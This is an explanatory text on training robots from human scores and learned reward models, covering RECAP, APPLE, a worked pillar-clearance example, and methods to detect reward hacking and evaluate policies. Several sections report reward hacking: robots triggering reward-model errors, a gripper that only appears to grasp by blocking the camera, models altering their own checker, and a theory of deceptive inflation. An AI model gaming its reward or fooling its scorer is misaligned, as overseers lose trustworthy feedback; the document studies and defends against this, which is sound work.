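In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one policy for laboratory tasks such as moving test tubes on corrections alone, and another on the same corrections plus useful parts of the robots' own attempts. Across seven comparisons, the second policy's gain in success rate was on average 2.21 times as large as the first's, and its gain in tasks per hour was 2.15 times as large. A trained model chose the useful parts, so these results measure the value of judging the robots' attempts, not the value of having a person score each one.

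A test in simulation found no gain. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, taught a robot arm to move a chess king between named squares. They started with a policy that had learned from 1,000 demonstrations and succeeded 32% of the time, then added 1,000 of its own attempts, each labelled as a success or failure. They repeated this with 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 attempts. Neither RECAP-style training nor marking every action in a successful attempt as positive did better than copying the demonstrations. Corrections from an automatic coach brought no consistent gain either.

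Each policy made 1,000 test attempts, so a large effect would have been hard to miss. The policy did respond to the labels, succeeding 30% of the time with a "positive" label in its input, 24% with a "negative" one and 26% without a label. Exaggerating the effect of the positive label slightly gave 31%, but exaggerating it further lowered success to 23%, so pushing harder towards the predicted improvement reduced success here too. Kripner and Straka left out RECAP's pre-training with advantage labels and its human corrections, either of which may be essential.

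They also found that a large value function memorised how each training attempt had ended, which made its labels uninformative, so they switched to a smaller one and trained it for less time. *SimPT* (2026) identifies the same risk in standard RECAP, where the value function evaluates the same attempts it learned from. Its refined labelling method improved a real robot's success at plugging in an Ethernet cable. The refined policy solved all 18 situations that standard RECAP had solved, and others. Both versions learned from the same 1,672 attempts, so the improvement required no extra scoring.

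## A simulated obstacle-avoidance task in three rounds

This example is invented and small enough to check with a calculator. A wheeled robot passes a pillar on its way to a dock. Its policy is a single number, the clearance $c$ it leaves between itself and the pillar, which can be from 0 to 1.2 metres. The scorer rates each crossing on a continuous scale from 0 for hitting the pillar to 1 for a fully successful crossing.

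The reward model predicts the score from $c$ alone, using ridge regression without the penalty on large weights. After retraining, the robot always uses the clearance with the highest predicted score. The scorer is perfectly consistent, so any mistake must come from the choice of crossings to score or from the form of the model.

| Round | New scores | Model fitted to all scores so far | Clearance the robot picks | Predicted score | Actual score |
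|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 at 0 m, 0.5 at 0.2 m, 1 at 0.4 m | $2.5c$ | 1.2 m | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 at 1.2 m | $-0.03 + 3.52c - 2.63c^2$ | 0.67 m | 1.15 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 at 0.67 m | $0.02 + 2.98c - 2.23c^2$ | 0.67 m | 1.01 | 0.9 |

### Round 1

The first three scores lie exactly on the line $2.5c$. The line is highest at the end of the range, so the robot picks 1.2 metres, with a predicted score of 3.0, although the maximum score is 1. The prediction is wrong because nobody has scored a crossing wider than 0.4 metres, even though the scorer made no mistake and the model fits every score. ReQueST's first reward model made the same kind of error when it gave high reward to the far corner of its map.

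A more flexible model, such as a quadratic, doesn't help yet, because the best quadratic through three points on a line is the line itself. The fit is still wrong even though it has only one solution, unlike the earlier example in which three sets of rewards fitted the same two scores.

Clipping the predictions at 1 removes the impossible 3.0, but it also gives every clearance of 0.4 metres or more the same top prediction. The robot's choice then depends on how the program breaks ties.

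The designer could instead limit optimisation with a penalty, such as subtracting 3 points for each metre between a crossing and the nearest scored one. Past 0.4 metres, each extra metre then adds 2.5 points and subtracts 3, so the robot stays at 0.4. With a penalty of 2 points per metre, it would still go to 1.2. A penalty that grows with the square of the distance could make the robot take a cautious step to, say, 0.5, which a proportional penalty can't do because the model is a straight line.

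The penalty of 3 points per metre works here because 0.4 metres scores 1, but this is luck. If the first crossings had been at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 metres, with scores on the same line, the penalty would have kept the robot at 0.2 metres, which scores only 0.5, and the scorer would never have seen a wider crossing.

### Round 2

Without the penalty, the robot shows the scorer its crossing at 1.2 metres. The scorer gives this crossing 0.4 because it is safe but takes a needlessly long detour. This is probably the most useful score so far, and the scorer had the chance to give it only because the model was wrong.

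A straight line fitted to all four scores is $0.41 + 0.15c$, which still slopes upwards, so the robot would pick 1.2 metres again. The quadratic can now curve, and it peaks at 0.67 metres.

Scoring more crossings would not make the straight line work. A line is always highest at one end, so the robot can only pick 0 or 1.2 metres. If the robot keeps showing 1.2 and the scorer keeps giving 0.4, the line gets flatter until it is level after the sixth such score. If the robot then shows 1.2 once more, the seventh score makes the line slope down, and the robot picks 0 and drives into the pillar. A single score of 0 for that crossing makes the line slope up again, and the robot picks 1.2 metres every time from then on.

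### Round 3

The crossing at 0.67 metres scores 0.9 because it is a little wider than necessary. The refitted quadratic peaks at 0.67 again, so the robot would repeat the same crossing. The loop has therefore converged, even though the crossing at 0.4 metres scored higher in the first round, with a 1.

The model predicts only 0.86 for that crossing. The scores rise steeply up to 0.4 metres and then fall slowly, but a quadratic is symmetrical about its peak, so the best fit puts the peak too far from the pillar.

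Further rounds would hide the problem. Each new score of 0.9 at 0.67 metres brings the prediction there closer to 0.9, but no number of them would move the peak by as much as a centimetre. Someone who compared predictions with scores only for the robot's current behaviour would conclude the model was now accurate.

The simplest remedy is to keep the highest-scoring behaviour and compare it with the final policy. With a real scorer, the comparison needs repeated scores, because the highest score may be partly luck. Two scores that Yu and colleagues' workers gave the same clip typically differed by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. With that much noise, each crossing would need about 16 scores for a true difference of 0.1 to be twice its standard error.

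#### A query at 0.5 metres

The scorer has seen nothing between 0.4 and 0.67 metres, so 0.5 is a sensible query. If it scores 1, the quadratic hardly changes and still picks 0.67 metres, now with a predicted score of 1.03. A cubic curve, which doesn't have to be symmetrical, picks 0.56 metres from the same six scores. It does so even without the new score, so the form of the model matters more here than the extra query.

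The query is still useful to the designer. If the robot aims for 0.4 metres and drifts 0.1 metres towards the pillar, it passes at 0.3, where the first scores suggest a score of about 0.75. If it aims for 0.5, the same drift leaves it at 0.4, which scores 1. If the crossing at 0.5 had scored 0.8, the designer would have had a reason to stay closer to 0.4.

### When a wrong model is good enough

A model can be badly wrong about values and still pick the best option. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2023) gives an example with two options worth 20 and 3, and a model that assumes the first is always worth three times as much as the second. No fit can match both values, but every fit correctly ranks the first option higher. The ranking is still correct if the options are worth 20 and 18, although the model's error is then more than four times the difference between the two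 values.

They also prove a condition under which this works for linear models, which include the quadratic here because its prediction is a weighted sum of $c$ and $c^2$ plus a constant. If the model ranks the best option first whenever it is fitted exactly to a set of options just large enough to determine it, then it will pick that option however often each option has been tried. The clearance example doesn't meet this condition. Two crossings determine a line, and the line through the crossings at 0 and 0.2 metres ranks 1.2 metres first. Three crossings determine a quadratic, and the quadratic through the first three also ranks 1.2 metres first.

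Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, prove a more discouraging result about learning methods that do as well as possible when rewards are linear. For any such method, there is a task in which only one option breaks the linear pattern, yet the method's losses keep growing in proportion to the number of attempts. The proof works by taking an option that the method hardly ever tries and making it the best one.

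To handle models that are wrong about most options, they first test the linear model on one more option than is needed to determine it. If the test fails, the learner ignores the features and estimates each option separately. For a straight line, the test uses three crossings, and the first three in the example would have passed.

Economists have studied the same problem in sellers who set a price, watch the sales and refit their estimate of demand. *An Online Learning Approach to Buying and Selling Demand Response* (2017) describes how a seller who always trusts the current estimate may settle too early on the wrong price, a problem called incomplete learning. According to *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026), even a seller who experiments optimally and has a model of the right form might not learn the true demand curve.

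*Learning Underspecified Models* (2022) describes a more encouraging case, in which a seller fits straight lines to a curved demand and still reaches the most profitable price. This probably works because the seller's line predicts demand, and price multiplied by demand peaks in the middle even when demand is a straight line. In the clearance example, the robot's line predicts the score itself, so the predicted score can't peak in the middle. Building some knowledge of the task into the model may therefore help more than collecting extra scores.

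### APPLE

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *APPLE*, used scores to teach a real wheeled robot, a Clearpath Jackal, to drive through obstacle courses. The robot already had a conventional planner, a program that compares possible movements several times a second and picks one based on distance to obstacles, progress and closeness to the planned route. Learning changed only the planner's eight settings. These include the top speed and the inflation radius, a margin the planner adds around obstacles, so the robot's clearance is partly learned.

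A neural network predicts the score a person would give if the planner used a given group of settings in the robot's current situation. The robot then uses the group with the highest predicted score. Like TAMER, this method doesn't plan ahead.

One version of APPLE chooses from a short list of ready-made groups of settings, and another can pick any values within fixed ranges. The short list prevents the error in round 1, since the robot can't choose a setting more extreme than those on the list. The robot can still misjudge which group suits an unfamiliar place. APPLE also typically failed to learn without a reasonably good list to begin with.

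#### Simulated tests

Wang and colleagues trained APPLE in 250 simulated obstacle courses and tested it in 50 others, with 20 runs in each. Once per simulated second, a program scored the robot on how fast it was moving in the direction of its route. The program gave 2.5 million scores, which would take a person 29 days without a break at that rate.

Both versions beat the planner's default settings and APPLI, an earlier method that learns settings from a person's corrections and applies the ones learned in the places most like the robot's current surroundings. Three score levels worked significantly better than two. Adding more levels helped little, except that the version with free choice of settings did much better with continuous scores. With those scores, it outperformed APPLR, which learns from a hand-written reward, in 29% of the test courses.

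The scoring program was obviously flawed because it rewarded speed even when the robot was about to enter a narrow gap, where a person would want it to slow down. APPLE did well anyway, perhaps because the planner still handled the obstacles.

#### Physical tests

One of the researchers walked behind the real robot with a game controller and pressed a button whenever it drove badly. The program recorded a score twice a second, and counted it as "good" if the researcher hadn't pressed the button. Training took about 30 minutes and ten trips through the course, with five groups of settings to choose from.

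| Average time to finish | Default settings | APPLI | APPLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training course | 143.1 s | 79.8 s | 75.2 s |
| New course | 150.5 s | 86.4 s | 83.9 s |

Each average comes from five runs. The improvement over the default settings is large, but *APPL* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the difference between APPLE and APPLI was not statistically significant. On a later course, the robot took 109.2 seconds with the default settings, 88.8 with APPLI and 76.4 with APPLE, and the difference between APPLI and APPLE was significant. However, APPLE had just received feedback on that course and built on what APPLI had learned, whereas APPLI's corrections came from an earlier course.

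Counting silence as approval saves a lot of work, but it rewards any bad driving that happens while the person is looking away. It also loses detail, because someone who presses the button only for bad driving would probably stay silent at both 0.4 and 0.67 metres in the invented example, giving the robot no reason to prefer either distance.

The experiment is good evidence that half an hour of simple scores can tune a real robot. But the person was trying to reduce the travel time, which a stopwatch could have measured, so the experiment doesn't test whether scores can teach a preference that is hard to write down. Wang and colleagues call for a larger study with people who have different levels of expertise and different standards.

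### After APPLE

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed *APPLV*, the newest method in this family, without human scores. They trained a vision-language model to predict planner settings from examples produced by an expert's rules and by APPLR, then improved it with a hand-written reward for progress, speed and avoiding obstacles. On 300 new simulated courses, APPLV succeeded in 87.2% to 94.3% of runs, depending on the planner, compared with 73.2% to 85.4% for APPLR. On a real robot, it completed all six runs with each of two planners, but only one of six with the type of planner that APPLE had used.

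With one of the four planners, training on the hand-written reward raised the share of simulated runs that ended in a collision from 0.8% to 8.9%. The share that ran out of time fell from 9.2% to 0.7%, and the success rate stayed at about 90%. The average benchmark score, which combines success with speed, still went up. An owner might well prefer occasional timeouts to occasional collisions, and a person scoring the runs could have reflected that preference in the scores.

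#### Scores for whole paths

*Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the clearance example. People watched overhead videos of robots crossing rooms and used a slider to score each path from 0 to 1. The researchers also told them what the robot was doing, such as carrying dangerous lab samples or looking for a fire extinguisher. After removing people who skipped control questions, contradicted themselves or differed strongly from the group, the researchers kept 4,402 scored paths from 22 of the 49 participants. This makes the data more consistent, but it may also exclude people whose unusual preferences are genuine.

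A neural network fitted to these scores was off by 0.16 on average on new paths, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with people's scores. Collisions with objects had a correlation of −0.39 with the scores, while the smallest distance to an object had a correlation of almost zero. People may still have cared about clearance, because a linear correlation can miss a preference for a moderate distance.

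The researchers then plotted the network's predicted scores for 101 paths that passed people at different distances. The scores were low for paths close to a person and fell again when the detour became too wide, as in the invented example. The best distance also depended on the job, which a reward model that used clearance alone could not take into account. It was larger when the robot carried lab samples or fragile goods, and smaller when the robot was looking for a fire extinguisher.

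Nobody scored these 101 paths, so the predictions show what the network had learned rather than what people thought of each path. The researchers also did not train a robot on the predictions. A robot that searched for the highest predicted score might find paths where the network was badly wrong, as in round 1.

*A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation Robots* (2026) uses ratings from people who followed the robot in a virtual warehouse with obstacles. The simulation paused at random moments so they could rate the robot's competence and the clarity of its intentions from 1 to 5. Random pauses capture ratings of ordinary driving, which people might not bother to score if they chose when to press a button.

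#### Other kinds of feedback

In several recent navigation studies, people give feedback in forms other than scores. In *HALO* (2025), they answer five yes-or-no questions about the view from the robot's camera, such as whether the robot can turn left or is in immediate danger. A program then turns the answers into a ranking of possible actions. People can keep their previous answers while nothing changes, which saves work on long recordings.

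*CHOP* (2026) trains navigation policies on people's comparisons of paths. With a reward model learned from these comparisons, three policies left 14.2%, 15.6% and 40.2% more room around obstacles on recorded scenes. Their paths also came 50% to 59% closer to the ones people preferred. The second result is stronger evidence, because more room isn't always better, as the detour in round 2 shows.

In *CueLearner* (2025), a person says whether the robot's current action is right or should turn further clockwise or anticlockwise. The researchers gave 500 such answers in under 40 minutes, and the resulting policy guided a real four-legged robot through several obstacle courses with only minor scrapes. This kind of feedback would have helped in round 3, where a score of 0.9 at 0.67 metres didn't show the robot which way to move. "A little closer to the pillar" would have sent it towards 0.4 metres.

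## Finding errors and judging the result

A robot trained with predicted rewards usually learns to collect more of them, whether or not it gets better at the task. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high predicted reward, or a high score from a person, without the robot doing the task as intended. The cause may be a mistake in the reward model or limits on what the scorer can see, and these need different tests.

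### When predicted reward rises and scores do not

The clearest sign of reward hacking is a predicted reward that keeps rising while people's scores for new episodes level off or fall. Checking for this takes about five minutes a round. The program records 20 episodes of the new policy from random starting positions and mixes in 10 from earlier rounds to show whether the scorer's standards have drifted. The scorer rates them all without seeing the predictions or round numbers. The new episodes should be a random sample, because the program picks unusual episodes for its regular queries.

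The designer then plots the average prediction, the average blind score and the gap between them. These invented numbers are for the wheeled robot, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Round | Average predicted score | Average blind score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 9.1 | 5.2 | 3.9 |

If the difference between prediction and score has a standard deviation of 2 points, the average difference over 20 episodes has a standard error of 0.45. The change from 0.2 to 0.4 is therefore too small to distinguish from chance, but the jump to 1.9 is hard to explain by chance. The designer should go back to the policy from round 2, add the badly predicted episodes and their scores to the training data, and refit the reward model. Those episodes can't be used as a test again, so the next round needs new test episodes.

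*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of language models trained against automatic checkers, names these patterns. In a plateau, the true reward stalls while the predicted one rises, as in round 3. In a divergence, the true reward falls, as in round 4. In a rebound, early attempts at hacking fail and disappear, then hacking returns and succeeds. The review describes rebounds in models that could modify their own checker. Few robots can do that, but rebounds are still a reason to keep measuring after one good round.

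Robots trained on learned rewards show the same gap between predicted reward and actual success. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a simulated robot learned a nut-assembly task using only rewards from a general vision-language model. The predicted reward climbed throughout training, but the robot never completed the task. The model often classified the task as complete too early, and the robot learned to trigger those errors.

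In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) compared several reward models on 40 tasks, most of them simulated. Each robot started with random actions, and its only reward was the model's estimate of its progress. Robots reached a 50% success rate on only seven tasks with GPT-5 and five with Gemini, both general models from late 2025. Most of the failures were reward hacking, in which predicted progress was high but the robot rarely succeeded. With SOLE-R1, a model trained to estimate progress, robots reached 50% on 24 tasks. When they failed, the model's predictions were more often low as well, but too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from. Such failures are less dangerous because the designer can see that training has stalled.

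The models missed brief events, misjudged partly visible objects, and gave credit for unfinished jobs when objects were close together or lined up. For example, a wheeled robot could get credit for stopping just short of its dock. Reward hacking increased substantially when Schroeder and colleagues trained a version of their model only on expert videos, so examples of failure seem important to include in the training data.

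For language models, researchers have measured how far training on one reward model can go before the true result starts to fall. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robot policies, this limit is largely unstudied in robotics. Until there is a general rule, designers will have to measure the gap between the reward model's score and the true result for their own robot.

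### When failures rise along with success

One kind of failure can become more common even as the success rate rises. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer as the reward model. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of failures in which the arm opened the upper drawer rose by 10.9 points. Both rates rose in all five training runs. When the reward was the simulator's own measure of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

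The researchers then ran the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's measure of completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with corrected images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The blind test would probably have missed this. In simulation, Robometer's average score rose by 0.137 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a person had given 1 for the right drawer and 0 for anything else, their average score would have risen by 0.102. The gap between the two averages would have grown by only 0.035, far too little to detect with 20 episodes.

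This happened because of how Robometer scored the starting policy's failures. Most of them achieved little and received low scores, but opening the wrong drawer looked like progress. Before training, the average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts together. Training moves a policy from behaviour with low predicted scores to behaviour with high ones, so both successes and wrong-drawer failures replaced the attempts that achieved little.

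The formula for training with a penalty on leaving the reference policy gives a rough estimate of the effect's size. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%, so the other 68.7% must have scored about 0.18 on average. If every attempt gets the average score for its outcome, the formula multiplies each outcome's share by $e^{\text{score}/\eta}$, with $\eta = 0.5$. Rescaling the shares to add up to 100% gives 30% successes, 23% wrong-drawer failures and 47% other failures. The measured rates after training were about 27%, 25% and 48%.

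Luo and colleagues turned this explanation into a check to run before training. A person labels the starting policy's episodes by outcome, and the reward model scores them. If a type of failure has a higher average score than the behaviour it could replace, training will probably make that failure more common. The check was correct in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made the prediction before training. It takes 120 to 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 for one of their training runs.

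For the wheeled robot, the designer could give crossings labels such as "stuck", "hit the pillar" and "scraped it and docked". If crossings where the robot scraped the pillar and docked have an average predicted score of 6, and the average for all crossings is 4, the reward model needs correcting first. The check works only for failures that somebody has thought to label.

Training more gently only slowed the growth of wrong-drawer failures. The remedy in the last row of the table was to change the images. After each simulated attempt, the program put every object not named in the instruction back where it had started, rendered the images again and gave them to Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then earned nothing. This method needs a simulator but no human labels. It wouldn't help with a scraped pillar, because the pillar doesn't move.

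### When the scorer can't see the mistake

Blind scoring also fails if the scorer is fooled. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. People judged its behaviour from video, and the robot learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The reward model may have predicted people's judgements well even though those judgements were wrong.

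Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a theory of feedback from people who see only part of what happens. The scorer sees an observation $o(\tau)$ of the trajectory $\tau$ and has to guess what really took place. If $B(\tau' \mid o)$ is the probability the scorer gives to trajectory $\tau'$ after seeing $o$, the trajectory appears to be worth

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B\big(\tau' \mid o(\tau)\big)\, G(\tau')$$

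Training on this person's feedback raises the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of the true return $G$.

Suppose the camera can't see behind the pillar. A wide route in full view is worth 3 points. A short route behind the pillar is worth 4 if the robot touches nothing and 0 if it scrapes the pillar. The robot scrapes it half the time, so the short route's true average is 2. A trusting scorer who assumes that 90% of the hidden passes are clean will value them at 3.6, and the robot will learn to go behind the pillar. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which means that the policy looks better to the scorer than the best policy would, and that the scorer overestimates it more than the best policy. The robot does not have to intend to deceive anyone to meet this definition.

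A suspicious scorer causes the opposite problem. Suppose the robot now passes cleanly 95% of the time, which makes the hidden route worth 3.8 points. The scorer still assumes that half the passes end in a scrape, so they value the route at 2. The robot will then take the wide route for 3 points, giving up 0.8 points to stay in view. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification.

Their main theorem covers cases where no truly best policy looks best to the scorer. In those cases, a policy that does look best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best policy. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, a standard model of how people choose, and that the same behaviour always produces the same observations. It covers comparisons rather than scores, but someone who has to guess what happened behind the pillar would presumably make the same mistake with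 either.

Modelling the scorer's beliefs can help, but it can't always recover the missing information. If two outcomes look identical to the scorer, feedback can't show how much each is worth. In four small simulated tests, the standard method never found the best policy. A method given the scorer's beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

Showing the scorer more of the scene is more reliable. OpenAI added thick white lines to the gripper scene so that people could judge depth. Telling the arm to lift and measuring whether the object leaves the table would also work. For the wheeled robot, a second camera could cover the far side of the pillar and a bumper sensor could record contact. If full coverage is impractical for every episode, Lang and colleagues suggest mixing judgements from partial views, which are easier to collect, with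 some from full views. A large difference between the two on the same episodes would show that the partial view hides something important.

### When the model learns the wrong feature

A reward model can fit accurate scores by relying on something that happens to accompany success. If every good crossing in the data passes to the left of the pillar, a model that rewards going left fits the scores as well as one that rewards leaving enough room.

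Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this in three simulated robot tasks. They used comparisons instead of scores, and a program that knew the true reward supplied the answers. They trained each reward model on 52,326 comparisons, tested it on 1,770 comparisons between other trajectories, and then trained robots on its predictions.

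| Task | Test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, the learned reward scored the bad policy 45.0 and the good one 3.4, so the error was in the reward model rather than the training algorithm. The robot had learned to fold its arm and spin very fast, because high speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data. In the feeding task, the spoon in the training data nearly always approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a smaller signed distance to the mouth, which keeps falling below zero once the spoon has passed it, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

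The data was less varied than the number of comparisons suggests, because 324 trajectories are enough to make 52,326 different pairs. The training and test trajectories were all made by adding random actions to a skilled policy, so the test had the same gaps as the training data.

Noise in the answers made the policies much worse while test accuracy stayed high. Missing information caused a similar problem. The feeding robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when its reward model could detect the food on the spoon. Without that information, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4.0% of the time. Data from a new sensor therefore has to go to the reward model as well as the scorer's display.

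The sign of this failure is a strange but consistent habit, such as always passing on the left. One test is to change a single feature and see whether the predicted score changes. For example, the designer could mirror the room in the simulator, so that a good pass on the left becomes an equally good pass on the right. If the predicted score drops, the reward model is relying on which side the robot passes. Tien and colleagues similarly calculated how sensitive the learned reward was to each input.

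Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved the reaching task. It did not help with feeding, where the robot needed the faulty input, the distance to the mouth. For scratching, adding an input that recorded whether the robot had completed a scratch made a large difference, although the model could already have derived this from its other inputs. Penalising behaviour unlike the training data made performance worse, because the robot found ways to exploit the penalty too. For the wheeled robot, the simplest remedy is probably to score good and bad passes on both sides.

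### Measuring a reward model

The designer can test a reward model on episodes that it did not learn from. Suppose the wheeled robot's scorer grades five such crossings on the scale from 0 to 4:

| Crossing | Scorer's grade | Predicted grade |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3.6 |
| B | 3 | 3.1 |
| C | 2 | 2.4 |
| D | 2 | 1.8 |
| E (hit the pillar) | 0 | 2.7 |

The average error is $(0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 2.7)/5 = 0.76$ grades. This average is easy to understand, but a harmless error and a dangerous one of the same size raise it equally.

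The false-positive rate is the share of bad crossings that the model rates as good. If a good crossing needs a grade of at least 2.5, then C, D and E are bad. The model rates E as good, so the rate is one in three. False positives are the errors that training is most likely to exploit. The reward models trained on real episodes in the ReQueST navigation test would have had a very high false-positive rate, since they recognised no unsafe states.

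Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It is a version of Kendall's $\tau$, the measure used to test Robometer, and compares a reward function's ranking of behaviour with a person's:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that have the same order under the reward function and in the person's ranking, and $Q$ is the number that have opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. A completely reversed order gives −1.

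The five crossings make ten pairs. The scorer gave C and D the same grade, so $Y_0 = 1$. The model wrongly puts the collision above both C and D, so $Q = 2$. The other seven pairs agree, and there are no ties in the predictions:

$$\sigma = \frac{7 - 2}{\sqrt{9 \times 10}} \approx 0.53$$

Without the collision, the coefficient would be 0.91 and the average error 0.28, so a test set with no bad crossings would have made this model look excellent. Muslimani and colleagues likewise recommend ranking clearly different kinds of behaviour. In their small test world, the coefficient for 12 varied trajectories was close to the coefficient for 1,200.

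The coefficient also gives every pair the same weight. In one example with four kinds of driving, the reward function orders five of the six pairs correctly, which gives a coefficient of 0.67. But it gets the most important pair wrong, ranking a car that crashes on one trip in ten above a car that stays parked.

The trajectory alignment coefficient helps people choose between reward functions. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners picked the better of two in 65% of cases without the coefficient and 93% with it. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up in which 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the coefficient and 20% if not. The groups had only six and five people, so the size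 of the difference is uncertain.

#### Why a good measurement doesn't guarantee a good policy

All of these measures average over recorded episodes, but training changes which episodes occur. A scoring error that affects one crossing in a thousand barely changes the test results, but it will affect nearly every crossing if training makes the robot repeat the wrongly scored behaviour.

Tien and colleagues' results show that test accuracy can be a poor guide to the final policy. One reward model with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5% that had learned from less data. In the drawer study, Robometer also did well on the usual test, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, close to chance. Only 17% of the failures were of this kind, so the overall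 figure hid the problem.

Statistical guarantees have a similar limit. *No Free Checker* discusses conformal failure detection, which uses past episodes to set an alarm threshold with a known error rate. The guarantee holds while the policy stays fixed, but weakens if the policy trains against the detector. Poor measurements are therefore a good reason to reject a reward model, but even if the measurements are good, the robot still needs to be tested.

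### Deciding that the job is done

The acceptance test should use the final policy without further training, and the designer should set the pass mark beforehand. Suppose the wheeled robot makes 18 good crossings out of 20. Its success rate is 90%, but 20 attempts leave a lot of room for luck. With $\hat p$ for the observed rate, $n$ for the number of attempts and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval is

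$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 18 successes in 20 trials, this gives $0.836 \pm 0.137$, or about 70% to 97%. A robot that fails three times in ten could plausibly have produced this result. Even 20 out of 20 leaves a lower limit of 84%. With 180 out of 200, the interval narrows to between 85% and 93%. An owner who can accept one missed dock in ten trials, but not one collision in ten, should count the two separately.

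The test should include starting positions and obstacles that the robot did not encounter in training, with separate results for these. If the robot succeeds in all ten familiar crossings and eight of ten with a new chair in the room, the combined 90% success rate doesn't show that both failures happened with the chair. Two failures are too few to prove that the chair caused them, but they are a reason to run more tests with it.

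People who took no part in training should score the test, because the robot has learned behaviour that its trainer scores highly, and that behaviour reflects any blind spots and odd preferences the trainer has. *No Free Checker* describes the equivalent for automatic checkers, in which a separate panel scores the policy again. A policy that has only learned to satisfy the checker used in training passes the first scoring and fails the second. Human judges should watch from a different camera angle where possible, and crossings by an older policy should be mixed in without telling the judges which are which. If the outsiders' scores are much lower than the trainer's, the designer should ask them why, since the reason may be a hidden mistake or a real difference in taste.

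Judging the training method requires several training runs, since one good policy may be luck. Suppose three runs produce policies that succeed in 19, 18 and 9 of 20 attempts. The combined success rate is 77%, but none of the policies succeeds at that rate, and one of the three is poor. In the spacecraft study, Muslimani and colleagues trained five agents on each reward function, saved five versions of each agent near the end of training, and tested every version five times. The resulting 125 attempts per reward function are not independent, because attempts by the same agent tend to go well or badly together. An owner who needs only one working robot can choose the best policy, but should then test it again on new crossings, since the best of three results is partly luck.

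The test report should also state how many minutes people spent, including preparation, waiting and resetting the robot. OpenAI researchers needed two hours to write a reward formula for the backflip that a person had taught in under an hour, and the formula produced a less elegant flip. Counting only the answers can understate the time people spend. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024), people trained two methods on a simple simulated task, with 40 or 48 comparisons for each. At five seconds a comparison, this would take about eight minutes at most, but the sessions lasted between an hour and an hour and a half.

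Muslimani and Taylor also carried out the review that Kharyal and colleagues cite, which covered 45 comparison-based studies from 2012 to 2024. Fewer than half had tested their algorithms on people other than the authors, and only 41% of those had included non-experts. By these figures, at most nine of the 45 studies had tested on non-experts.

Simulated scorers can sometimes stand in for people. In Muslimani and Taylor's study with 16 people, their method did about as well with human answers as with simulated ones on one of the two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, by Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, compared simulated answers with those of a crowd for standing, walking and running, and found the simulated ones a good substitute only in some circumstances. These were all benchmark tasks with a reward formula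 that a program could use to generate answers. A preference for how much room to leave at a pillar has no such formula, so only people can test whether the robot has learned it.
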